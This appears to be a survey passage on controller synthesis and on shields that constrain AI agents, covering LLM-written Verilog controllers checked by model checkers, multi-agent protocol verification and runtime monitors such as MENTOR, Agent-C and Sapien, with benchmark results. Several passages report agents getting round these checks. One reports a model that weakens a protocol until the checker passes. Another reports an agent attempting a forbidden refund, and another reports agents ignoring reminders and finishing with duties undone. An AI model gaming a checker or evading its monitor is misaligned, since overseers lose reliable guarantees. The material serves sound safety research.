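SemML 2.0 reduces its machines in stages, starting from a strategy that may allow several correct moves. It first uses a SAT solver to select one next state for each state and input, to keep the resulting machine small. It then uses a second set of SAT queries to look for the smallest number of groups into which the states can merge. If the machine is too large for this, the tool uses a faster method that finds fewer reductions. It fixes the outputs only after merging the states.

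Even if each stage finds an optimum, the choice of next states limits which states can merge later. Křetínský and colleagues suggest combining the two steps in future work. This could produce smaller machines, but they would still be limited to the original strategy.

Strix and ltlsynt use an existing algorithm, MeMin, for the merging step, which is also exact only relative to its starting point.

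SemML produces fewer circuits when it tries to shrink them, even without proving that they are minimal. Křetínský and colleagues also tested a fast mode that skips the SAT-based reductions. It produced 1,392 circuits instead of 1,375, but their relative size rose from about 1.5 to 2.6. Proving that no smaller machine exists would be much harder than reducing its size.

An engineer who wants a provably smallest machine should probably apply bounded synthesis to small components. Finkbeiner and Klein propose this for bounded cycle synthesis, which is limited to smaller specifications than tools like Acacia+ can handle. A programmer would divide the system into modules small enough to inspect, and write specifications instead of code for some of them. The minimality guarantee covers each module separately, so the combined system may still have more states than necessary.

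### Several controllers that see different inputs

The results so far assume a single controller that reads every input. Hiding some inputs makes a controller harder to find, because it must behave identically after any two histories that differ only in the hidden inputs. The algorithm must then track every automaton state that the hidden inputs could have led to. If the specification is given as an automaton, this adds an exponential blow-up. For LTL, the translation to an automaton already causes a larger blow-up, so the problem stays 2EXPTIME-complete, as Kupferman and Leshkowitz note.

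The synthesis problem can become undecidable when two controllers see different inputs. Suppose two processes together implement the arbiter that grants only open requests. Process 1 sees only $r_1$ and sets $g_1$, and process 2 sees only $r_2$ and sets $g_2$. They can still satisfy the specification by taking turns, because they run in step and can both count steps. Process 1 may grant on odd steps and process 2 on even steps, each only if its own client has an open request. Each process needs three states: the other's turn, its own turn with a request waiting, and its own turn with none waiting.

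As with the earlier three-state arbiter, no client waits more than one step. But a client that makes a request on the wrong turn has to wait even if the other client is idle, because its process can't detect this. Together, the two processes can reach four combinations of states, one more than the single arbiter needs.

This specification has a simple solution, but no algorithm can solve the problem in general. The standard proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program. The environment separately prompts each process to write out the machine's computation. The specification requires their outputs to be identical if the environment prompts both at once, and to fit together as successive steps of the computation if it prompts one slightly later. Neither process can see when the other was prompted, so they can be sure of meeting these requirements only if both write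 out the true computation. The specification also requires this computation to halt. Suitable processes therefore exist exactly when the Turing machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every Turing machine.

Bounded synthesis can still search for a solution, as it did for the two-process arbiter described earlier. Schewe and Finkbeiner show that this works for any arrangement of processes, and the tool can keep increasing the limit on the number of states. The search will eventually find a finite-state solution if one exists, given enough time and memory. If none exists, the search may never end, and the engineer can't tell from a long run whether to keep waiting.

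For a single controller, BoSy avoids an endless search by also looking for a winning environment strategy, since one of the two searches must succeed. No such second search can exist for distributed controllers in general, because their synthesis problem is undecidable. If every unrealizable specification had a finite proof of unrealizability that a program could recognise, running both searches side by side would always give an answer, and the problem would be decidable.

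*Natural Synthesis* notes that parameterized synthesis, the problem of finding one design that works for any number of clients, is also undecidable, and so is checking a proposed design for every number of clients. An engineer can synthesise or verify an arbiter for two clients, then three, then four, but success at one size doesn't prove that the design works at the next.

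## Can a learned model write the controller if a checker verifies it?

A proof that a controller satisfies its specification depends only on the controller and the specification, so it holds whether a solver found the controller, an engineer wrote it or a language model guessed it. Büchi and Landweber's first procedure already relies on this when it checks candidates from a list, but the list is impractically long. A language model that usually proposes a correct controller within a few tries would make that list unnecessary.

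*NeuroSynt* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues) had already coupled a neural network with model checkers in this way. Large general-purpose models have since made the approach competitive with the best synthesis algorithms.

### The repair loop

*Natural Synthesis*, which appeared in May 2026, uses reasoning models. These are language models that generate a long stretch of intermediate text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), before they answer. The method works as follows:

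1. The model reads the specification and writes a controller in Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware.
2. A conventional program translates the Verilog module into a circuit of gates and latches.
3. A model checker compares the circuit with the specification, using at most ten minutes and 32 GB of memory.
4. If the circuit violates the specification, the model receives the offending trace and repairs the module.

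The experiments allowed two rounds of repair. The model reads the specification in the competition's format, where one line can state a requirement for all clients. Verilog is similarly compact, so the model can use its tokens to solve the problem instead of writing out long formulas or lists of gates.

The model checker tests each guarantee separately, under all the assumptions, so the feedback also shows which guarantee failed. Suppose the learned model writes an arbiter that always gives client 1 priority. The arbiter passes mutual exclusion and response 1 but fails response 2. The counterexample could be a trace where both clients make requests at every step and client 2 never gets a grant.

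### How many specifications the models solved

The researchers ran two models on all 1,586 specifications from the 2025 synthesis competition, after removing names and comments that might hint at a solution:

| Model | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 solved 170 more specifications than the competition's winner. Its lead over SemML 2.0, the newest symbolic tool, is smaller, since SemML 2.0 found machines for 1,391 specifications in an almost identical set. GPT-5.5 therefore solved about as many as SemML 2.0 at the first attempt, and more after repairs.

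It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the counterexamples. A second attempt can succeed by luck, and the paper reports no run where the model tried again without seeing a counterexample.

Reasoning made a much larger difference. These are the first-attempt results at each setting:

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.5 solved | Average reasoning tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved | Average reasoning tokens |
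|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 0 | – | – |
| Low | 911 | 1,025 | 630 | 1,082 |
| Medium | 1,287 | 3,450 | 903 | 3,490 |
| High | 1,378 | 5,343 | 1,193 | 14,841 |
| Extra high | 1,392 | 6,892 | – | – |

Without reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 solved only 8% of the specifications, which is some evidence that it wasn't reciting solutions from its training data. The competition's specifications are public, though, so familiarity may still have helped. Memorisation wouldn't make a verified module less correct, but it would make the score a worse guide to how the model would do on a new specification.

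### Why GPT-5 did much worse in an earlier test

Two months earlier, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) had reached a much less favourable conclusion. A table in *Natural Synthesis* lists its best GPT-5 result as 229 specifications solved out of 1,586, but Egolf and colleagues tested only 433, all known to be realizable. GPT-5 therefore solved 53% of the specifications it attempted, not 14%.

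The set-up was also less generous. GPT-5 had one attempt at each specification, on medium reasoning, with at most 16,384 output tokens. Writing and checking the controller together could take no more than ten minutes. The model wrote its controllers either in AIGER, a format that lists numbered gates, or in SMV, the model checker's own input language:

| Outcome | AIGER | SMV |
|---|---|---|
| Correct controller | 150 | 229 |
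| Ran out of tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Syntax error | 145 | 51 |
| Violated the specification | 48 | 40 |
| Model checker timed out | 0 | 41 |

In both formats, more attempts failed because of syntax errors or the token limit than because the controller broke the specification. If all 123 SMV attempts that failed because of syntax errors or the token limit had produced correct controllers, GPT-5 would have solved 81%.

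A workshop version of *Natural Synthesis* lists four key differences from this earlier test: it includes unrealizable specifications, uses Verilog, supplies counterexamples and allows more reasoning. It doesn't list the change of model, which probably matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 solved 81% of the full set on medium reasoning with no counterexamples, so neither counterexample-guided repairs nor higher reasoning settings can explain most of the gap. The main remaining explanations are the newer model, the output language and the tighter limits, and no experiment separates their effects.

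In the earlier test, Egolf and colleagues also let Qwen, a much smaller open model, guess repeatedly without feedback for ten minutes per specification. It solved 50 specifications in SMV, with a median of nine attempts, and four in AIGER. On one specification it failed 522 times.

The symbolic tool ltlsynt found controllers for 396 of the 433 specifications, in an average of 4.6 seconds. GPT-5 took an average of 107 seconds when it succeeded in SMV. All the language models together solved only five specifications that ltlsynt did not. Egolf and colleagues suggest running both kinds of tool in parallel. This still seems sensible now that the models are stronger, because an engineer loses little by giving the fast tool a few seconds first.

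### Specifications that no controller meets

The prompt in *Natural Synthesis* also covers unrealizable specifications, for which no controller exists. The model must itself classify each specification, and if it classifies one as unrealizable, it writes a module that acts as the environment. The model checker then tests whether this module satisfies the assumptions and always makes the controller violate a guarantee. Of GPT-5.5's 1,392 first-attempt solutions, 640 were controllers and 752 were environment strategies.

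Against a Mealy controller, an environment strategy proves unrealizability only if the environment moves first. For example, a Mealy machine can satisfy $\Box(r \leftrightarrow g)$ by copying $r$ to $g$. But an environment module that reads the current $g$ and sets $r$ to the opposite value would violate the formula at every step, and a model checker that checked only the formula would wrongly accept the module as proof of unrealizability. The prompt doesn't specify which side moves first, and the paper describes no separate check for this.

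This doesn't show that any of the 752 strategies is wrong. But the competition's data has only 419 specifications labelled unrealizable and 709 with no label, so the labels cannot confirm at least 333 of the verdicts. An engineer could settle whether the strategies are correct by checking that no current input of the environment module affects its current output, which is easy on a circuit. Comparing the verdicts with those of a symbolic tool would also expose mistakes.

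### Designs for any number of clients

Verilog modules can have parameters, so a model can write one design for any number of clients. The researchers derived 57 parameterised specifications from the competition set and asked for one module for each. Verifying a module for every size is undecidable, so they checked each module at selected sizes, up to the largest in the competition, and returned a counterexample if any failed.

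Averaged over three runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 35.0 of the 57 at the first attempt and 38.3 with counterexamples. GPT-5.5 solved 35.7 either way. When the task was to write a module for only the largest size, the averages were 38.3 and 41.0, so the general design was only slightly harder to find. The best symbolic tools solved 19 of these largest cases.

"Solved" means less here than it does for a fixed size, because passing all the checks doesn't prove that a design works at sizes that weren't checked. Suppose a module takes turns among the clients and stores the current client's number in five bits. It could pass every check up to 32 clients and still never serve the 33rd. Counterexamples are as reliable as before, since one failing size proves the design wrong. An engineer who needs 40 clients can set the parameter to 40 and run the model checker again, which gives a full proof for that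 size if the check finishes.

### Starting from English

The researchers also wrote an English description of each of the 57 specifications, with the parameter set to its largest competition value. Gemini 3.1 Pro either wrote a module directly from the description or first translated the description into a formal specification. The researchers checked the modules against the original, hand-written formula. The model solved an average of 31.7 specifications when it worked directly and 30.0 when it translated first, so translating first did not help it find a correct design.

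An engineer would normally have no hand-written formula, so the model checker would have to verify each module against the learned model's translation. On average, 33.7 modules satisfied that translation, but only 25.7 also satisfied the original formula, so a module can pass the check and still be wrong if the translation is inaccurate.

### What a verified module is missing

Once a module has passed the model checker for a fixed formula, it is as correct as a synthesised one. But the check must cover everything that synthesis would guarantee. SMV allows a machine to get stuck with no next step, and if this leaves the machine with no infinite traces, it satisfies every formula. Egolf and colleagues ran the model checker with an option that rules this out. They also checked that the controllers were deterministic by running two copies on the same inputs and looking for differences. The circuits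 in *Natural Synthesis* avoid both problems because a circuit always has exactly one next state.

A module written by a learned model has no guarantee until the check finishes. The model checker timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 controllers, but the synthesis algorithm still provides grounds for believing that they are correct. The checker also timed out on 41 of GPT-5's controllers, which an engineer has no comparable reason to trust. *Natural Synthesis* reports that timeouts left a significant fraction of cases unresolved, so some of the modules it counts as failures may be correct.

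When the loop fails, we still don't know whether a controller exists. GPT-5.5 left 119 specifications unsolved after two repairs. Any of them might be realizable, and more attempts might help. A synthesis algorithm can also run out of time, but with enough time and memory it would determine whether a controller exists.

The model also makes the choices that the specification leaves open, such as which client goes first. A solver makes these choices arbitrarily, while a language model's choices reflect its training. They may follow good engineering practice or be ones the owner would object to, and the proof holds either way. The model's Verilog does often look like code an engineer would write, though the paper doesn't test whether people find it easier to understand.

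### From a verified module to a smallest machine

The loop has no step that reduces the number of states in a module, and it doesn't show that this number is the minimum. But if a module with $N$ states passes verification, the minimum is at most $N$, and bounded synthesis can search for a module with fewer states.

The tool would first list the module's reachable states and merge those that behave alike. It would then use the solver to look for a correct machine with one state fewer, and repeat this until no smaller one exists. For example, given the original arbiter specification, a model might produce the three-state arbiter that tracks pending clients. Merging would remove no states, but the solver would find a correct machine with two states and then show that one state is too few.

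The upper bound makes the search finite, since the engineer already knows that a controller exists, but it doesn't make the hardest query easier. In Finkbeiner and Schewe's arbiter experiment, where the minimum was eight states, going straight to the query for seven would have saved less than two of the 38 seconds spent on failed queries. The bound is more useful when the solver times out, because the engineer still has a correct machine and knows how many states above the minimum it could be.

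Some modules have far too many states for this. One example in *Natural Synthesis* is a detector that must signal once each of 27 clients has reported since the last signal. The module is 18 lines long and stores one bit for each client. It can reach every combination of these bits except the one where all are on, because it signals and resets when the last client reports. That makes $2^{27}-1 = 134{,}217{,}727$ states, and no solver could search for a controller with just under that many.

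In this case, a short argument proves minimality without a solver. Suppose two histories leave different sets of clients that have reported since the last signal. At least one client, say client 5, is in one set but not the other. Call the set that contains it the first. Let every client outside the first set report at the next step, and nobody after that. The controller must signal after the first history, because every client has reported, but not after the second, because client 5 has not. The two histories must therefore lead to different states. Every incomplete set of clients can occur, so a correct controller needs at least $2^{27}-1$ states, exactly as many as the module has. The model wrote a state-minimal controller that is also short and fairly readable, but the loop established only that it was correct.

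Synthesis tools already automate part of this reasoning for a given machine. Renkin and colleagues look for a set of states in which no two can be merged, and use its size as a lower bound in their search. Křetínský and colleagues use a SAT solver to find a larger set. Neither bound applies to the formula itself.

### Coordinating several agents

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern to produce rules for language-model agents that work together, sharing files or equipment and sending each other messages. Such agents can block each other. For example, one might hold a file and wait for a server while another holds the server and waits for the file.

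The model Claude Opus 4.6 first lists the agents, the locks on shared resources and the channels for messages, then writes a step-by-step protocol for each agent. The model checker TLC explores every order in which the agents could act and every choice the protocol leaves to them. It checks that the agents never deadlock, that no two agents hold the same lock at once, and that no locks or messages are left over at the end. These are all safety properties. Xia and colleagues deliberately don't require the work to finish, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft.

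The checker, TLC, passed 30 of 48 protocols at the first attempt and the other 18 after at most four repairs. In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey together. The first protocol let the analyst stop after answering each researcher once. TLC found a 97-step trace in which the reviewer asks a researcher for revisions and the researcher sends a new request to the analyst, who has already stopped. The researcher, the reviewer and the editor then wait forever. The model changed the protocol so that the analyst continues until every researcher is done. After a similar repair for the reviewer, TLC found no violation in 7.7 million states.

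TLC's proof covers a bounded model, normally with at most three messages waiting in each channel. TLC reports a violation if a protocol could exceed that limit, so longer queues don't go unnoticed. A more serious problem is that when the checker times out, the learned model may simplify the protocol until the check finishes, removing behaviour that the task needed. This happened on some of the hardest tasks. *Natural Synthesis* keeps the formula fixed, so a repair cannot make the requirement easier to meet.

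The agents themselves remain language models. Each receives its part of the verified protocol as instructions, and a monitor blocks messages and lock requests that the design doesn't include. But the monitor doesn't enforce the order of the steps, so an agent can still cause a deadlock by doing permitted things in the wrong order. Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, using GPT-5-mini for the agents and 432 runs each:

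| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol as instructions, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol as instructions, without this monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so many runs left some work unfinished.

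Verifying the protocol also helped. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, all with the monitor, agents ended in deadlock or livelock in 31.1% of runs when they followed a protocol TLC had rejected, and in 14.1% when they followed the repaired and verified version. The proof rules out deadlock in the protocol, so the remaining failures must come from what the proof doesn't cover, such as agents that depart from their instructions or repeat permitted steps without making progress.

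## How can a synthesised machine constrain an agent whose behaviour is learned?

A synthesised machine can choose every action an agent takes, or it can check each action that a learned policy proposes. A machine that does this checking is called a shield. It blocks or replaces any action that would break the specification and allows the rest.

In an agent that handles refunds, the machine can choose every action, deciding when to look up the order, check the customer's identity and pay, while a language model only writes the messages. The proof then covers the whole sequence of actions, including liveness properties such as "every accepted refund is eventually paid". But the engineer has to specify everything that matters about the job, and *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) points out that writing a complete specification can be as hard as building the system. A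 shield needs only the most critical rules, such as "never pay the same refund twice", and leaves the other decisions to the language model.

A shield can also simplify certification, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent works. Bloem and colleagues suggest certifying the shield instead of the complex design behind it. The owner can then replace the agent without repeating the proof.

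### The first shields

Bloem and colleagues designed their shields for hardware. One example is a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. It has three rules:

1. The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
2. Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

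The third rule makes the permitted lights depend on the previous ones, so the shield has three states:

| Previous lights | Permitted without an emergency | Permitted in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Highway green | Highway green, or both red | Both red |
| Both red | Anything except both green | Both red |
| Farm road green | Farm road green, or both red | Both red |

To test the shield, Bloem and colleagues planted a bug in a controller. If the last car left the farm road at a rare moment, the controller switched the green light straight from the farm road to the highway. The shield has to change that output, either to red for both roads or to green for the farm road, but it leaves correct outputs alone.

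After a correction, the shield can't determine which of the permitted outputs the controller should have given. It therefore tracks every possibility until later outputs rule some out, so that it doesn't treat a correct output as another error. The shield may change outputs for at most $k$ steps in a row, and one step is enough for the traffic light. If the controller makes another error during recovery, the shield still enforces the rules, but its changes may no longer be small.

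*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. In one example, a policy opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds one or two litres per second, users draw up to one litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

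The shield has to act well before the tank overflows. If the policy opened the valve at 94 litres and nobody drew any water, the level could reach 100 before the valve was allowed to close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because users could drain the remaining 3 litres before the valve was allowed to open again.

To find these limits, the algorithm solves a safety game in which the environment chooses the water levels and the shield chooses the valve settings. The game has 602 states. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can avoid a violation forever. At each step, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game inside this region.

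The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the pipe can deliver three litres per second and the model assumes less, the tank may overflow even though the shield works as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to include everything the real environment might do, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as how much energy the heater uses.

The shield can restrict the policy to a list of safe actions before each choice. It can also check the action the policy chooses and replace it if it is unsafe, which works even for an already trained policy that wasn't designed for a shield. A policy trained with this second kind of shield still needs it after training, because the policy may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

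*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically generates a model of a simulated grid world and computes a shield once, before training. In one test, the agent must cross slippery ground without falling into lava, and the engineer can set the shield's risk threshold.

### Why the smallest controller makes a poor shield

A shield should permit every safe action, so that the agent can use what it has learned. A state-minimal controller implements only one strategy, which may do almost nothing. For the traffic light, the smallest controller has a single state and keeps both lights red forever, which satisfies all three rules but prevents anyone from crossing. A shield that permits every safe output needs three states, because the permitted outputs are different in each row of the table.

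A shield that permits every safe action can need many more states than the smallest correct controller. Suppose an agent must never pay any of ten invoices twice. The smallest correct controller has one state and never pays anything. A shield that permits every safe payment must record which invoices the agent has paid, so it needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states.

A requirement to pay each approved invoice would exclude the controller that never pays, but bounded synthesis would still return a single payment schedule. As Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues point out in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, a shield built from a single LTL controller forces the agent to copy that controller at every step. The engineer might as well remove the agent and use the controller directly.

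Minimisation is still useful here. A safety specification fixes which actions are safe after each history, so an engineer can build a shield that permits all of them and then merge the states that behave alike. This gives the smallest fully permissive shield, which has three states for the traffic light. Unlike a controller that chooses every action, the shield shows an auditor only which actions the agent may take, not which it will take.

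Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, address the same trade-off with probabilities. They use an agent's logs to compute an upper limit on the risk of irreversible harm during a task. A shield that always halts the agent meets any limit, but they call it "safe and useless". Their algorithm instead forbids one action at a time until the risk is low enough, starting with those that reduce the risk most relative to how much forbidding them hinders the task. The limit covers any agent behind the shield, and seven agents caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 test episodes. It depends on the assumption that a short list of facts captures everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next.

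No shield can permit exactly the runs that satisfy a liveness property, such as the requirement that the agent eventually send a report. If the shield permits waiting at every step, the agent may wait forever. If it forbids waiting after step 100, it excludes a correct run in which the agent sends the report at step 101.

### From a written manual to a shield

Shields for tool-using language models have to deal with rules written in ordinary prose, actions that contain names and amounts, and tools that reply in free text. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, which appeared in October 2026, address all three. Their example is a manual for booking business trips, with these rules:

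- Check the distance before making any booking.
- Don't book a flight if the distance is below 500 km.
- Book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

MENTOR first uses a language model to translate the manual into formal rules. A second model writes example runs and labels each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program then checks whether the rules classify the runs the same way. If they don't, the first model either revises the rules or flags the label as wrong, and a third model settles any remaining disagreement. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the examples doesn't prove the translation correct.

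The first two rules become LTL formulas:

$$\neg(\mathit{train} \lor \mathit{flight})\;\mathcal{W}\;\mathit{checked}$$
$$\Box(\mathit{short} \to \Box\neg\mathit{flight})$$

An agent could satisfy both by checking the distance and then stopping, so MENTOR adds a duty to complete a booking:

$$\Diamond(\mathit{train\_ok} \lor \mathit{flight\_ok})$$

The agent ends its work by calling "done", so these formulas describe finite runs, and "eventually" means before the run ends. MENTOR keeps a separate copy of the formulas for each route, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal.

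MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. Each position records what the agent still has to do or avoid. Calling "done" wins the game only if no duty remains open.

MENTOR computes a strategy template from this game. At each position, the template marks some calls as unsafe and others as making progress towards an open duty. The agent may choose any safe call, even one that makes no progress. This leaves the agent much more freedom than a single controller would.

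A call can be unsafe even if it breaks no rule immediately. Suppose a manual requires the agent to issue a refund before it finishes, but forbids refunds after the agent closes the customer's ticket. If the agent closes the ticket before issuing the refund, it can never finish correctly. The template marks closing the ticket early as unsafe because the algorithm looks ahead in the game.

The template covers only the choice of tool. For the arguments of a call, such as the travel class, MENTOR uses separate constraints and an SMT solver. The third rule becomes "if the class is business, business class must be allowed", and whether it is allowed depends on what has happened so far. If the arguments break a constraint, the solver looks for values that satisfy it.

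The last component is the labeller, a language model that turns free text into facts the shield can check. It reads the user's request and records the route, the class and whether the traveller gave an urgent reason. When the distance tool replies in prose, the labeller chooses a label such as "at least 500 km". The shield then applies its rules deterministically, but correctly only if the labels are right.

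Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The run could go like this:

| Agent's proposal | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|
| Book a train | Blocks the call and advises checking the distance |
| Book a flight | Blocks the call for the same reason |
| Check the distance | Runs the call, which returns 700 km, and reminds the agent that a booking is due |
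| Book a business-class flight | Blocks the call and advises economy class |
| Book an economy flight | Runs the call, which succeeds and fulfils the duty |
| Call "done" | Accepts |

MENTOR can deliver its advice as text in the tool's reply, which works with any model. If the engineer has access to the model's token probabilities, MENTOR can also intervene while the model writes a call. It assigns zero probability to tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progress. The boost grows each time the agent ignores a useful call. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately can form a forbidden combination.

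### How much MENTOR helped

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted a task as solved only if all five runs succeeded. These are some of their results with advice delivered as text, in per cent with standard errors:

| Agent | Type of task | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Operations | 51 ± 7 | 72 ± 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34 ± 7 | 61 ± 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23 ± 6 | 26 ± 6 |
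| Qwen3 | Healthcare | 23 ± 7 | 92 ± 4 |

MENTOR raised the score of every agent tested, although the improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks is well within the margin of error. The baselines are also uncertain, since the paper gives both 45% and 28% for unshielded Qwen3 on the same operations tasks. This is a reason for some caution about small improvements.

Blocking bad calls was often not enough. For Gemma 4 on operations tasks, AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, reached 62%. DynaGuard, which asks a language model to judge each call, reached 28%, well below the result with no shield. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about asking the user for confirmation. In a task where the user wanted a business class booking that the rules forbade, AgentSpec correctly blocked it in 13 of 20 runs but didn't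 suggest an alternative, and five runs ended without any flight.

Checking the arguments of tool calls also matters. In one benchmark, the agent has to look up a patient's details and then register the patient, but the scoring program doesn't check the arguments of the registration call. Of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that this program counted as successful, 68% registered details that didn't match the agent's own lookups. With MENTOR's text advice, none of the successful runs had this fault.

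Anand and colleagues also changed the labeller while keeping the rest of the shield the same. These are the percentages of tasks that the Qwen3 agent completed correctly in all of three runs:

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 39 |
| Small Qwen3 model trained for labelling | 68 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 44 |

With no shield, the same agent succeeded in all five runs on at least 33% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, so a shield with a poor labeller was far worse than no shield. The choice of labeller made little difference on retail tasks.

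The results also depended on which model translated the manual into rules. On operations tasks, the Qwen3 agent completed 64% of tasks in all three runs with rules written by Claude Opus 5 and 68% with GPT-5.5's, but only 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8. On retail tasks, however, it completed 46% with Claude Sonnet's rules and 39% with Claude Opus 5's, so the better translator of the operations manual was not clearly better on the retail one.

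### Checking calls as the model writes them

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more direct approach, a system called Agent-C. Engineers use a small language, with terms such as "before" and "after", to write rules about the order of tool calls. For example, an agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the user successfully and the order belongs to that user.

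As the language model writes a call, Agent-C uses an SMT solver to check whether adding the call to the history would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again, with a penalty on the rejected choice, until the model produces a compliant call or runs out of attempts. With open models, Agent-C can go back to a single argument, but with most commercial models it has to request the whole call again.

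Agent-C can also query the company's database. In one test, a user who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its instructions forbade it. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the one on record and blocked the refund.

In retail and airline tests, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The design should produce 100% if the rules and the database are accurate, so the effect on task completion is more informative. The share of tasks completed while following the rules rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

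These numbers don't show whether Agent-C or MENTOR is better, because MENTOR's score requires five successful runs in a row and Anand and colleagues didn't test the two systems side by side. The main design difference is that Agent-C corrects the call the agent is making, while MENTOR also computes which calls would help the agent finish its remaining duties.

### What a gate can enforce

A gate is a shield that decides whether to allow each action before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves exactly which policies a gate can enforce when actions are irreversible. To enforce a policy in this sense, a gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it allows never violate the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes an action in a run that complies with the policy.

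By Ray's theorem, a deterministic gate can achieve both if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell which finite histories are still free of violations. The theorem assumes that the facts the gate checks are correct, so it doesn't cover a labeller's mistakes.

Enforcing a safety property is straightforward. The gate tracks the history with an automaton and blocks any action that would lead to a violation. Blocking is always safe in Ray's model because a blocked action has no outside effect. In the water tank, by contrast, leaving the valve alone can cause an overflow.

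If the policy isn't a safety property, some run violates it even though every finite prefix of that run could still be extended to a compliant run. A transparent gate has to allow each action in the violating run because the agent might still comply, so it allows the whole violation.

Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation:

$$\Box(\mathit{pay} \to \Diamond\,\mathit{confirm})$$

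The gate has to allow a proposed payment because the agent might confirm it at the next step. If the agent never sends the confirmation, the money has already gone and the gate has no action to block. The gate could prevent this violation by refusing all payments, but then it would also refuse those the agent was going to confirm.

A different kind of monitor could hold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, and then release both. This works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment having gone through.

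Refusing to let the agent finish doesn't solve the problem either. A shield that rejects "done" while a payment is unconfirmed enforces the safety property that the agent never finishes with an unconfirmed payment. An agent can satisfy this property by checking its account balance forever. In practice, the run eventually ends. On the benchmark with the operations, airline and retail tasks, MENTOR stops refusing "done" after 25 calls, and the agent has a limit of 40. An agent that ignores the reminders can therefore end its run without fulfilling the duty.

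A deadline makes the agent's failure to act visible but doesn't ensure that it acts. If the agent must send a confirmation within three calls after a payment, the gate can block everything except the confirmation once two other calls have gone through. But the agent can keep proposing calls that the gate blocks. If the deadline is in minutes, the agent can miss it by doing nothing.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine from Google, writes a new policy for each task before the agent sees any outside text. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy might let the agent read the list of transactions and then send money only to a sender on that list, for the matching amount. Even if an attacker takes full control of the agent, these policies rule out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another. But Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge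 that an attacker can still persuade the agent to stop working, because stopping involves no forbidden call.

An engineer who needs the confirmation should let ordinary software send it. A two-state controller can record whether a payment has just gone through and send the confirmation at the next step. Because the controller controls this action itself, the liveness guarantee holds as long as the confirmation system works. The language model can still decide which payments to propose.

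### Rules about amounts and names

Ordinary LTL can't compare amounts or names, because its propositions are only true or false. LTL modulo theories allows comparisons such as "the refund is at most the original payment" in place of propositions. Rodríguez and colleagues build shields for this logic by converting the specification into ordinary LTL.

Their main example has an integer input $x$ and an integer output $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be greater than 9. If $x$ is at least 10, the current $y$ must be no greater than $x$. The method has four steps:

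1. It replaces the comparisons $x<10$, $y>9$ and $y\leq x$ with three propositions.
2. It works out which combinations of propositions are possible and adds this information to the formula. For example, when $x$ is below 10, $y$ can't be both greater than 9 and no greater than $x$.
3. An LTL synthesis tool computes a controller or a winning region for the new formula.
4. While the agent runs, the shield converts the actual numbers into propositions and checks them. If the agent's choice is unsafe, a solver finds a number that fits a permitted combination.

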